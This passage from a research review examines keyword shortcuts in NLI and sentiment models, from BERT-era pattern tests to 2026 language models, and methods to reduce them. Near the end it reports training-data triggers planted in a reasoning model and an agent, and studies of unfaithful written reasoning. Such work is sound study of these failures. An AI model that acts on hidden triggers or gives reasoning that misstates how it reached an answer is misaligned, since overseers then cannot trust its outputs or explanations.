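1. **Proposing patterns.** GPT-4o reads small batches of training pairs without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that is true or false for any pair. One such line checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, including "never", "not" and "don't". Of 625 suggestions, 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
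2. **Testing for a correlation.** The program runs each line on 5,000 pairs and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of so uneven a split if the pattern and the label were unrelated. The test uses 70% of the pairs, with a correction for the number of patterns, and a pattern has to pass again on the other 30%. The ten best go on.
3. **Screening on counterexamples.** Among pairs that contain the pattern but do not have the label it predicts, the program checks whether the model wrongly outputs that label more often than when the pattern is absent.
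4. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern and keep the relation between the sentences. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone. A different model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without being told the old label, and the program rejects the edit if the two labels differ.
5. **Measuring the change.** For each original pair x and edited pair x′, the program computes

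Δp = p(label | x′) − p(label | x)

A pattern counts as causally confirmed if the model's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

Step 2 ranks patterns partly by odds ratio. For a negation word in the hypothesis, the published shares imply roughly these counts among the 1,500 retested pairs:

| | With a negation word | Without one |
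|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 158 | 342 |
| Other pairs | 140 | 860 |

The odds ratio is (158/342) / (140/860) ≈ 2.8, so the odds of finding a negation are nearly three times as high in a contradiction as in another pair. All ten patterns passed the screening for both models. The verdicts from the edits, nine confirmed for BERT-base and six for RoBERTa-base, were the same in three training runs. Five of the ten show the range:

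| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change for BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 points | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
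| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last row's odds ratio of 10.01 seems to rest on about six retested pairs, five of them contradictions, though Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a strong correlation that models don't use. If the pattern had nothing to do with the label, five or more out of six would be contradictions 1.8% of the time. The edits lowered BERT's probability by nearly as much as those for negation in general, but 27 edits were too few to rule out chance. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34%. With the same average and spread, about 70 edits would have been enough. So the test did not show whether either model uses the pattern.

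The nine confirmed patterns also overlap with one another. Three are versions of word overlap, and five involve negations or absolutes such as "always", often in the same sentences. When patterns occur together, the editor removes them all in a single rewrite. In a published example about temples in Nepal, one rewrite removed four patterns and so counted as evidence for each. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each drop as an upper limit on that pattern's own effect.

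The drop could also understate the effect of negation as a whole. The Nepal rewrite replaced "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown". The new words aren't on the list of 21, so the code found no negation, but BERT may well treat "cannot" much as it treats "not".

Some of the drop may have nothing to do with shortcuts. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 45 strictly preserved the label. The borderline edits had softened the wording, for instance from "never" to "rarely", which should make a good model less confident of a contradiction. BERT had also already been trained on the original pairs and their labels, so any rewrite might make it less confident. A control would help, such as an equally large rewrite that keeps the pattern.

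The comparison with RoBERTa partly makes up for this. Both models received the same edits, and for three of the contradiction patterns RoBERTa's probability fell by less than 3 points on average, while BERT's fell by 7 to 10. Bad edits should have affected RoBERTa too, so this is good evidence that BERT depended more on those words.

### Why UNMASK found no sentiment shortcuts

For sentiment, UNMASK selected ten patterns each for SST-2 and IMDB, but only five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns occurred often enough to test. None passed, and the average changes were only −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, since they don't count opinion words as shortcuts. They also write that the models have "learned to ignore" these correlations, which is hard to believe. The patterns are lists of words such as "superb", "excellent"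 and "wonderful", and a classifier that ignored such words could hardly score 92% on IMDB.

More likely, the edits could not reveal the dependence. Editors had to remove "superb" and keep the review positive. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so they usually contain other praise. SST-2 sentences average 19 words and may contain no other praise. The editor then has to express approval in some other way to keep the sentence positive, even though the instructions forbid near-synonyms.

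Probabilities near 100% also hide the effect of a single word. Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence in a review and gets 5, which logistic regression turns into a probability of 99.3%. If "superb" contributed 1 and the edit removes it, the total falls to 4 and the probability to 98.2%. The word supplied a fifth of the evidence, but the probability fell by only 1.1 points, well short of the 3 points the test requires.

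UNMASK's results on toxic comments make it doubtful that the meaning of the words explains the null result. The pattern with the largest effect in those comments was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. Insults express toxicity just as directly as "superb" expresses praise. Perhaps an abusive comment contains less other evidence of its label once the insult is removed.

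The sentiment test could have detected a word that has no bearing on the opinion but changes the prediction a lot, such as a director's name in a short sentence. None of the selected patterns was of that kind, possibly because names are too rare in a sample of 5,000 texts to reach the top ten. The test was not designed to detect the error in "I expected it to be great", because detecting it requires keeping the opinion word and changing its context. The result also comes from one training run of one model, BERT-base, so it is weak evidence about sentiment models in general.

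### Searching for words that change the label

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, start from individual predictions instead of patterns. Metamorphic testing checks how a model's output changes when its input changes, so it doesn't need the correct answer. The researchers tested small fine-tuned models on SST-2, news topics and GitHub issues, but not on entailment. For each text that the model had classified correctly, an attribution method picked the most influential word. A language model then removed or weakened that word, or inserted a misleading one elsewhere, and the researchers checked whether the label changed.

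They accepted an edit only if a separate entailment model gave at least some support to each version entailing the other, and if the new text was not much less fluent than the old. When they deleted the most influential word from SST-2 sentences, DistilBERT changed its label 17.57% of the time. That rate fell to 1.71% when they counted only the edits that passed both checks. For rewrites by the language model, it fell from 7.10% to 2.54%.

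So a check on the edits ruled out most of the apparent failures under plain deletion, though those failures were not necessarily all invalid. Human annotators judged that 74% of a sample of plain deletions preserved the correct label, but that only 44% still read naturally. They also judged that most of the edits the entailment check rejected had kept the label, and they agreed with the check on 94.7% of the edits it accepted.

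Accepted edits can still change the sentiment of a sentence. They only needed an entailment score above 0.08 out of 1. In one illustration, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which scores 0.65. A model that changes its answer from positive to negative after this edit has not made an error. An entailment model may also use keyword shortcuts, which makes it less reliable for checking whether an edit preserved the meaning.

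The clearest example of a keyword shortcut in this study comes from the news data. When Chen and Besenk removed "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks, the model predicted a different topic. The agency's name has no bearing on the story's topic, so the model's correct answer had depended on an irrelevant word. A less clear example is BART, a larger model, which misclassified GitHub issues once the word "bug" was removed, even when the text still described an error. A developer who writes "bug" is usually reporting one, so the word is good evidence, and the model's fault was that it made too little use of the rest of the text.

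## Do large language models still rely on keywords?

Large language models can learn a keyword shortcut from a handful of examples in a prompt. In November 2026, researchers tested eight models, and all of them seemed to use clues typical of MNLI when other words were missing. But the same models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of new, complete sentence pairs that avoided the best-known clues. It is harder to say how often a misplaced keyword still misleads the best models, because most recent tests remove words, and few put a word where it points to the wrong label.

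### A planted word in the prompt

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model learns a shortcut from the examples in its prompt. They gave each model four labelled reviews and added either a word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of every example with one of the two labels. They then added the same text to test reviews with the other label. A model that has linked the added text to a label, instead of judging the reviewer's opinion, will get these reviews wrong.

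The models came from two older families, GPT-2 and OPT. (The number after "OPT" is the size in billions of parameters.)

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | Change with the planted word | Change with the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 50.2% | −0.2 | −4.1 |
| GPT2-large | 63.3% | −51.1 | −48.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | −5.8 | −21.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | −0.8 | −27.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | −8.5 | −23.6 |
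| OPT-13B | 96.0% | −20.6 | −33.7 |

Adding the text only to the examples, or only to the test reviews, changed accuracy by less than 5 points in nearly every case. The large drops appeared only when it was in both places, so the models must have learned the link from the prompt. Most negation tests lack a control this good. (Tang and colleagues give the planted word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another. "Water" would be the better choice, since "movie" already goes with low ratings in some review data.)

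When the prompt contained eight examples, planting the sentence in one of them caused a larger drop than planting it in four. The drop was generally smaller when the prompt included more examples, and it was largest when the planted text came at the end.

Tang and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, because the planted word lowered GPT2-large's accuracy by an average of 33.7 points over three review datasets and GPT2-base's by only 1.0. But GPT2-base scored 50.2% on SST-2 without the planted word, which is no better than guessing. It had learned almost nothing from the examples, so it had no real ability to lose. It also wasn't immune to shortcuts, since the planted sentence cut its accuracy on product reviews from 52.4% to 9.9%.

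The OPT models don't show a steady trend with size either. On SST-2, the largest lost the most, but the three smaller ones are in no clear order. GPT2-large, which is smaller than all the OPT models, lost more than any of them. On product reviews with the planted sentence, OPT-13B lost 34.6 points and the smaller OPT models lost 49 to 59. When the task was to find the director's name in a question about films, the loss from a planted word fell from 15.6 points for OPT-1.3B to 6.6 for OPT-13B.

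The survey by Song and colleagues lists model size as a cause of shortcut learning. It draws on earlier work to explain that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, including misleading ones. That may be why GPT2-large was much more vulnerable to a planted word than GPT2-base. But models may not keep getting worse as they grow, since a larger model should also be better at recognising the intended task.

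### Added negation and step-by-step reasoning

Models also learn associations during training. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested for these by adding a negated statement, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of 3,000 MNLI pairs, much as the earlier stress tests had done. They asked each model for either the label alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by the label.

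| Model | Label only: original | Label only: negation added | Step by step: original | Step by step: negation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 54.3% | 81.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 53.1% | 72.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 39.8% | 64.7% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5% | 59.7% | 79.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2% | 51.6% | 65.3% | 52.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4% | 38.1% | 69.6% | 46.3% |

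GPT-4 lost 31 points when it gave only the label, slightly more than a fine-tuned BERT had lost on a similar test in 2020.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but for negation the effect depends on the model. Reasoning cut GPT-4's loss to 23 points, and to 16 when the prompt also included three worked examples. It cut Gemini-Pro's loss from 23 points to 7.5. But both Llama 3 models lost about 2 points more with reasoning, and Mistral's loss rose from 11 to 23.

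As with the older models, the negation word may explain only part of these losses. Yuan and colleagues also added phrases without a negation, such as "and red is red", repeated five times. With these at the end of the hypothesis, GPT-4 scored 71.2%, apparently with step-by-step reasoning, 13 points higher than with a negation. Gemini-Pro, GPT-3.5 and Mistral scored within 3 points of their results with a negation, so only GPT-4 shows a clear extra effect of negation. It also labelled more pairs "contradiction" on the negation test, as expected if it relied on a keyword shortcut.

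Two of the six added statements, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", are also less certain than "green is not red". A careful reader could doubt them and might label an entailed hypothesis "neutral" once it includes one. About a third of the pairs are entailments and a third of those would get a doubtful statement, so this alone could lower a model's score by 11 points, though it wouldn't explain the extra contradictions.

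The effect was much smaller for sentiment. Adding the same statements to SST-2 sentences lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2%. Among the Llama 2 models, the loss shrank with size, from 8.0 points at 7 billion parameters to 4.1 at 13 billion and 0.7 at 70 billion. The models output "negative" more often, which suggests that "not" and "no" had some influence, but the predicted label changed for few sentences. Perhaps an odd remark about colours matters less when a model is judging a reviewer's opinion than when it is checking whether every part of a hypothesis follows from the premise.

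### Entailment with the nouns removed

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested newer models differently, by removing words that a reader would need. Without its nouns, the Lion King hypothesis would be something like "The of The is no longer enthusiastically attended". A reader couldn't tell whether that follows from the premise, but it still contains the "no" associated with contradiction.

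They tested eight language models on MNLI and on the three rounds of ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a trained model and so left fewer such clues. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_intact − c)

Here s_intact and s_altered are the scores before and after the change, and c is the score from guessing, 33.3% with three labels. R is 100 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model falls to chance. OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training data, went from 90.8% to 73.3% on MNLI without nouns:

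R = 100 × (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3) = 100 × 40.0 / 57.5 ≈ 70

These scores include a correction, because models often give damaged text the same answer nearly every time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each answer's average score over all the pairs before picking the highest-scoring answer. This raised DeepSeek's R from 22 to 49. They couldn't do this for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, which returned no scores for the answers.

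The table gives uncorrected accuracy on intact text and R without nouns. Fine-tuned RoBERTa is there for comparison.

| Model | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
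| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Models that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. RoBERTa shows the same contrast, so it seems to come mostly from the datasets.

Model size made little difference to R. The two OLMo 3 models learned from the same data, and on MNLI R was 70% for the larger one and 68% for the smaller. In the negation test by Yuan and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model lost more points than the 8-billion one (14.8 against 10.6), but it had started further above chance, so R was similar for the two models, at 64% for the larger and 63% for the smaller.

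Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found little evidence that the models do well on damaged MNLI pairs because they saw MNLI during training. They searched an earlier version of OLMo's training data for 13-word stretches of the test items, and found matches for the premises of 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round and 21% of those in MNLI. If familiarity with the text explained the results, the models should have been more robust on ANLI than on MNLI. They were also no more robust on pairs with a familiar premise than on other pairs. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a reliable difference, in both directions, and chance alone would produce about 4.

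They then split MNLI into easy and hard pairs with a hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If clues in the hypothesis help a model when words are missing, its score should fall less on the easy pairs. OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones when nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. When only nouns and verbs were left, its score fell more on the easy pairs. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8 showed the same pattern.

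The hosted models did not consistently show the expected difference. Without nouns, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. DeepSeek showed the expected difference only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok showed no reliable difference. Their training data are secret, so these models may have memorised MNLI. They may also use clues that the simple classifier misses, such as lexical overlap.

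### Sentence pairs no model had seen

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. For the first style, they were given MNLI's instructions and examples from its training data, and for the second, instructions that ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and a pair stayed in only if they agreed with that label. This left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 in the second style. Each of the other 52 pairs combines an early version of a Wikipedia sentence with a later one.

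The figures are values of R.

| Model | No nouns: MNLI style | No nouns: cue-free | Nouns and verbs only: MNLI style | Nouns and verbs only: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
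| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MNLI's style than on the other pairs. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested this way kept less on the MNLI-style pairs. The hosted models fit this pattern, although they hadn't on MNLI itself. No model can have memorised these pairs, so memorisation can't explain the result.

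Part of the reversal may have another cause. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes adjectives and numbers as well as function words (grammatical words such as "not", "the" and "of"). The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so more of their content may remain. The clues are also stronger in the MNLI-style pairs than in MNLI, with a hypothesis-only classifier scoring 65.5% on the former and 54.3% on the latter. Language models wrote the hypotheses in the MNLI-style pairs, and model-written hypotheses tend to reveal the label more than those written by crowd workers.

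On MNLI, OLMo 3 32B kept 38% of its above-chance performance when only nouns and verbs were left, and 59% when adverbs were left in too. On ANLI, keeping the adverbs raised the figure only from 8% to 9%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's word classes count "not" and "never" as adverbs, so negation is a likely reason that keeping adverbs helped on MNLI. But "not" is also real evidence about what a sentence means, and these results can't show whether the model used it that way or as a keyword shortcut.

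A high R doesn't always mean a model is relying on keywords. The same study removed the evidence passages from yes/no questions about biomedicine, and the five models tested kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. The questions contained few clues to the answer, so the models probably knew much of the biology already.

The most important limit is that the models scored 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free pairs, so they can judge entailment without the usual cues. A person who had to label "The of The is no longer enthusiastically attended" would probably guess "contradiction" too. Using a cue when the important words are missing is different from letting it override those words when they are present. To test for that error, the new pairs would have to include cues that point to the wrong label.

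### Misleading words in complete sentences

There is some evidence that associations override other words in complete sentences, though it comes from smaller models and a different task. The six open models in *How Language Models Process Negation* registered negations but often still gave the wrong answer. On prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where the model should prefer "mammal" to "frog", they chose correctly 45% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

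The researchers traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promoted answers associated with the negated word. When they stopped these layers from copying information from elsewhere in the prompt, Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the starting layer that worked best on the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so attention in the later layers can't explain all the errors.

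Late attention layers also carried much of the effect of the actors' names planted in GPT-2's training reviews.

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) studies a task closer to sentiment classification, in which language models label reports of violence in West Africa. It found that adding "brutally" to reports from Cameroon changed the label in 26% of cases, and that replacing the verb with "engaged" changed it in half. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because "engaged" suggests a fight between two armed sides, which matters if the label depends on who was fighting. The effect of "engaged" only just reached statistical significance, so it probably rests on few cases. "Brutally" is the better candidate for a keyword shortcut, because it describes how someone attacked and indicates little about the kind of event.

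### Emotion without emotion words

Sentiment models could depend so heavily on opinion words that they miss feelings the text doesn't name. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) tested this for emotions with 96 short scenes that contain no emotion words. One conveys grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and a small urn. Each scene has a neutral counterpart on the same subject.

Keeman tested six small open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. He trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the emotion from each model's internal activity. The probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones with an AUC of 1.000 in all six models, meaning they ranked every emotional scene above every neutral one. The information was present within the first 9% to 38% of the layers.

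To check whether the probe was responding to the vividness of the emotional scenes rather than their emotion, Keeman tested it on 24 detailed descriptions with no emotional content. The probe classified none of them as emotional.

Naming the emotion was harder. With eight possible emotions, the AUC of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B fell from 0.999 on texts with emotion words to 0.933 on the scenes without them. In the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models it fell by only 1 to 2 points, so emotion words seem to help a small model more than a large one. However, crowd workers wrote one set of texts and a clinical psychologist wrote the other, so missing keywords may not account for the whole drop.

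Disabling parts of the models gave a similar result. In the instruction-tuned 1B model, 12 of the 16 attention layers were critical for the scenes without emotion words, meaning that disabling any one of them cut accuracy by more than 20%. Only one layer was critical for texts with emotion words. The larger models had at most one critical attention layer for either kind of text. So the small model could name an emotion from a keyword with little processing, but needed much more of the network to work it out from the situation.

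An encoder behaved differently in a follow-up study, *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), which expanded the collection to 480 texts, including 192 emotional scenes with matched controls. In one scene, a man finds that his brother has made six withdrawals from his daughter's college fund. In the control, the fund's statement shows six routine deposits. A DistilRoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify emotions identified the correct one in 82.5% of texts with emotion words, but in only 5.2% of the emotional scenes.

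That score is below chance, which suggests the classifier wasn't just guessing at random. It gave all the emotions together an average probability of only 44%, so it must often have ranked "neutral" first, which was never the right answer for these scenes. Its seven categories also don't exactly match the eight target emotions. But the same mismatch applied to the texts with emotion words, and the classifier did well on those, so the missing words probably explain most of the difference.

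The two studies do not establish that language models understand emotion while encoders only spot keywords. Keeman trained the probes on the scenes, while the encoder had to handle a kind of text it had never seen. A probe also shows what information a model contains, not whether the model uses it in its answers. Although the scenes contain no emotion words, a word-counting sentiment program could still distinguish the emotional scenes from the controls to some extent, because words such as "death" and "wrong" appeared more often in the emotional ones.

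These studies show that a model can detect emotion without a word that names it. They don't test the opposite case, where a text says "furious" although nobody is angry. Testing this would show whether the keyword still misleads a model that can infer emotion from the situation.

### Reasoning models and agents

Grok 4.7 was the only model in the November 2026 entailment study that reasons before it answers, and the only one that kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Reasoning may explain the difference, but the comparison is shaky. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested Grok on only 400 pairs per task. With so few pairs, accuracy can easily be off by 2.5 points, which would change R on MNLI by more than 6 points. They also had to use Grok's uncorrected accuracy. Without the correction, DeepSeek's figure for MNLI would have been less than half as high. Mistral Large 3, the other model without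 a correction, also had an unusually small gap between the two tasks.

Grok seemed to use cues on the newly written pairs. With the nouns removed, it kept 50% on the pairs in MNLI's style and 42% on the cue-free pairs. Among the MNLI-style pairs, its score fell 22.7 points less on those that a hypothesis-only classifier could label than on the rest.

Reasoning can also change how a model interprets a word. "Some students passed" literally allows that all of them did, but most people take it to mean that not all did. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that reasoning models read "some" and "or" more literally when they think first. In a yes/no test, turning on thinking changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results on such words by 16.9 points. This might help explain why Grok scored lower on intact MNLI (71.8%) than on ANLI (77.9%), since a model that reads words literally will sometimes disagree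 with crowd workers. So when reasoning changes an entailment label, the model hasn't necessarily become less dependent on a keyword.

A model's written reasoning doesn't prove that it worked out its answer that way. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems such as (a − b) × c. The models relied less on the intermediate step, a − b, when the value of c made the answer easier to guess. If c is 0, for example, the answer is 0 whatever a − b is. Ignoring a − b is valid in that case, but the written step then shows little about how the model got its answer.

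*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) offers a stricter test. It counts a chain of reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right with a hint but wrong once the hint is removed. This is like taking a keyword out of a review, and it works even if the written reasoning looks convincing.

Training can teach a reasoning model to depend on a shortcut almost completely. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) studied a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of written words, and planted clues in the passages that came with its training questions. The trained model scored nearly 100% when the clue pointed to the right answer, 13% when there was no clue and close to 0% when it pointed to a wrong one. Without planted clues in training, accuracy stayed just above 60% in all three cases. Errors due to the shortcut rose sharply once training moved from written reasoning to reasoning in vectors. By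 then the model had also seen more examples with planted clues, so the change in reasoning may not be the cause.

A keyword can trigger an action as well as a label. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train an agent that could search the web or run code. They added a made-up tag that looked like a web index label to some of the factual training questions. When the tag later appeared in maths problems, unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 points on one test set and 19.9 on another.

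In the reverse experiment, tags that suggested code were planted in maths problems, but they hardly increased the agent's use of code on factual questions. During training, the agent had improved steadily at factual questions but barely at maths. Perhaps the shortcut formed only with factual questions because the agent was learning to succeed at them, so the reward strengthened whatever had come before a right answer.

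Preference data, which developers use to train models towards answers that people like, may contain natural versions of these tags. Ravuru and Srivastava found surface patterns that correlated with the preferred answers in RewardBench2, a benchmark for the models that score answers during such training, but they didn't test whether any of those models depends on the patterns. They have so far run their causal test only on BERT and RoBERTa. Running it on current language models would give more direct evidence than removing nouns does.

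## What reduces the dependence, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to weaken keyword shortcuts by deleting, balancing or editing examples in the data, and by changing the training, usually to give less weight to examples that a model could solve using a keyword. Several of these researchers measure success on HANS, which tests for reliance on lexical overlap, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean a model depends less on keywords.

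### Deleting and balancing examples

The simplest remedy is to delete the examples whose label can be guessed from a keyword. Gururangan and colleagues considered keeping only the Hard pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, but warned that this can create new artifacts. For example, deleting every contradiction with "no" in its hypothesis leaves the word only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

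In the MNLI sample from UNMASK, about 158 of the 298 pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis (53%) were contradictions. Deleting 88 of those contradictions would leave 70 among 210 pairs, or a third, and a negation word would no longer predict contradiction. Deleting all 158 would bring the share to zero, which would be just as informative to a model because a negation word would then rule out contradiction.

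Gururangan and colleagues prefer this kind of balancing. They point out that artifacts don't make any single example wrong, and that models can learn real inferences from the Easy pairs, for example that a dog is an animal.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can ever fully solve the problem. Balancing single words still leaves misleading word pairs, as their "very good" example showed, and balancing every combination would leave a model nothing to learn. They illustrate this with XOR, which gives 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match. Across the four possible inputs, neither digit alone predicts the answer, but the pair does. Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each one again with the opposite answer, and then no model could learn the rule.

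Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe a cycle in which dataset makers filter out the examples that current models solve easily, and larger models then solve the rest. Accuracy on HellaSWAG, a filtered test of common sense, rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take such gains as a sign that larger models detect subtler spurious correlations, though the models may also have become better at the task.

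Their argument is strongest against trying to remove every correlation. They grant in a footnote that balancing can remove some correlations and improve generalisation. Balancing "nobody" in SNLI would mostly undo a habit of the crowd workers, but doing the same for "amazing" in reviews would hide what people usually mean by the word. They suggest instead letting models abstain when the context is insufficient, and replacing large-scale fine-tuning with a few examples or none. Using only a few examples does not guarantee that a model avoids shortcuts, since the models that Tang and colleagues tested learned a planted one from four reviews in a prompt.

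### Training on edited examples

Counterfactual edits can balance words without deleting anything. Suppose a positive review names Spielberg, and an editor makes it negative but leaves the name in. In the logistic regression used earlier, the first training step on this pair changes the weight of "Spielberg" by

0.1 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0

The two versions cancel out for every word they share, so only the words that the editor changed gain or lose weight.

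Unfortunately, this also applies to relevant words that the editor left alone. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) give an example whose premise is that a lady's two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" becomes a contradiction when an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". From this pair, a simple model learns about the verb but nothing about "two", although "three" would also have made the hypothesis false. They prove that, in a linear model, edits covering too little of the meaning can be worse than no edits.

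They then tested this by training RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 SNLI examples. Each edited set contained 700 originals and 700 edits of one kind.

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed quantities | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

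Each kind of edit improved results on tests of the same kind and worsened them on the others shown here. Edits that replace whole phrases, a broader category, generalized better.

Mixing all kinds of edits also helped, but RoBERTa, a stronger model than BERT, still did better without them, scoring 73.8% on MNLI compared with 70.0% with the edits. BERT scored 60.2% after training on edited SNLI data and 59.7% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

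The edits were meant to reduce shortcuts, but they strengthened the one based on negation words. Hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original data, presumably because editors, like crowd workers, find negation a convenient way to write a contradiction. Joshi and He tested the shortcut directly on natural sentences, using MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after training on edits.

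### Editing the premise instead

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) avoids this problem by editing the premise and keeping the hypothesis fixed. "The boys are outside" follows from a premise about boys on a trampoline outdoors, but contradicts one that puts the trampoline inside. The hypothesis contains "outside" in both cases, so a model can't use that word alone to choose between the two labels.

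To choose the examples, Román Jaimes scores two-word phrases by

log count(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

This variant of LMI uses the logarithm of the count. Ordinary LMI ranked "in the" first for contradiction because the phrase is so common, although only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions. The variant gives "in the" a score of about 2.2, compared with about 8.2 for "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training data, always in contradictions.

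GPT-5 mini wrote the new premises, and both it and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to approve each one. Román Jaimes then took ELECTRA-Small, a small encoder already fine-tuned on SNLI, and trained it further on 14,631 original pairs and an edited version of each. In one variant of this training, he mixed in an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, drawing new ones for each pass through the data. As with contrast sets, consistency means labeling both the original pair and its edited version correctly.

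| Further training | SNLI accuracy | Consistent on 468 test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Originals and edits only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Originals and edits, mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs reduced the drop from 5.3 points to 1.0 without reducing the gain. This test also measures keyword dependence much more directly than HANS does. A model that uses only the hypothesis must give both versions the same label, so its consistency is zero.

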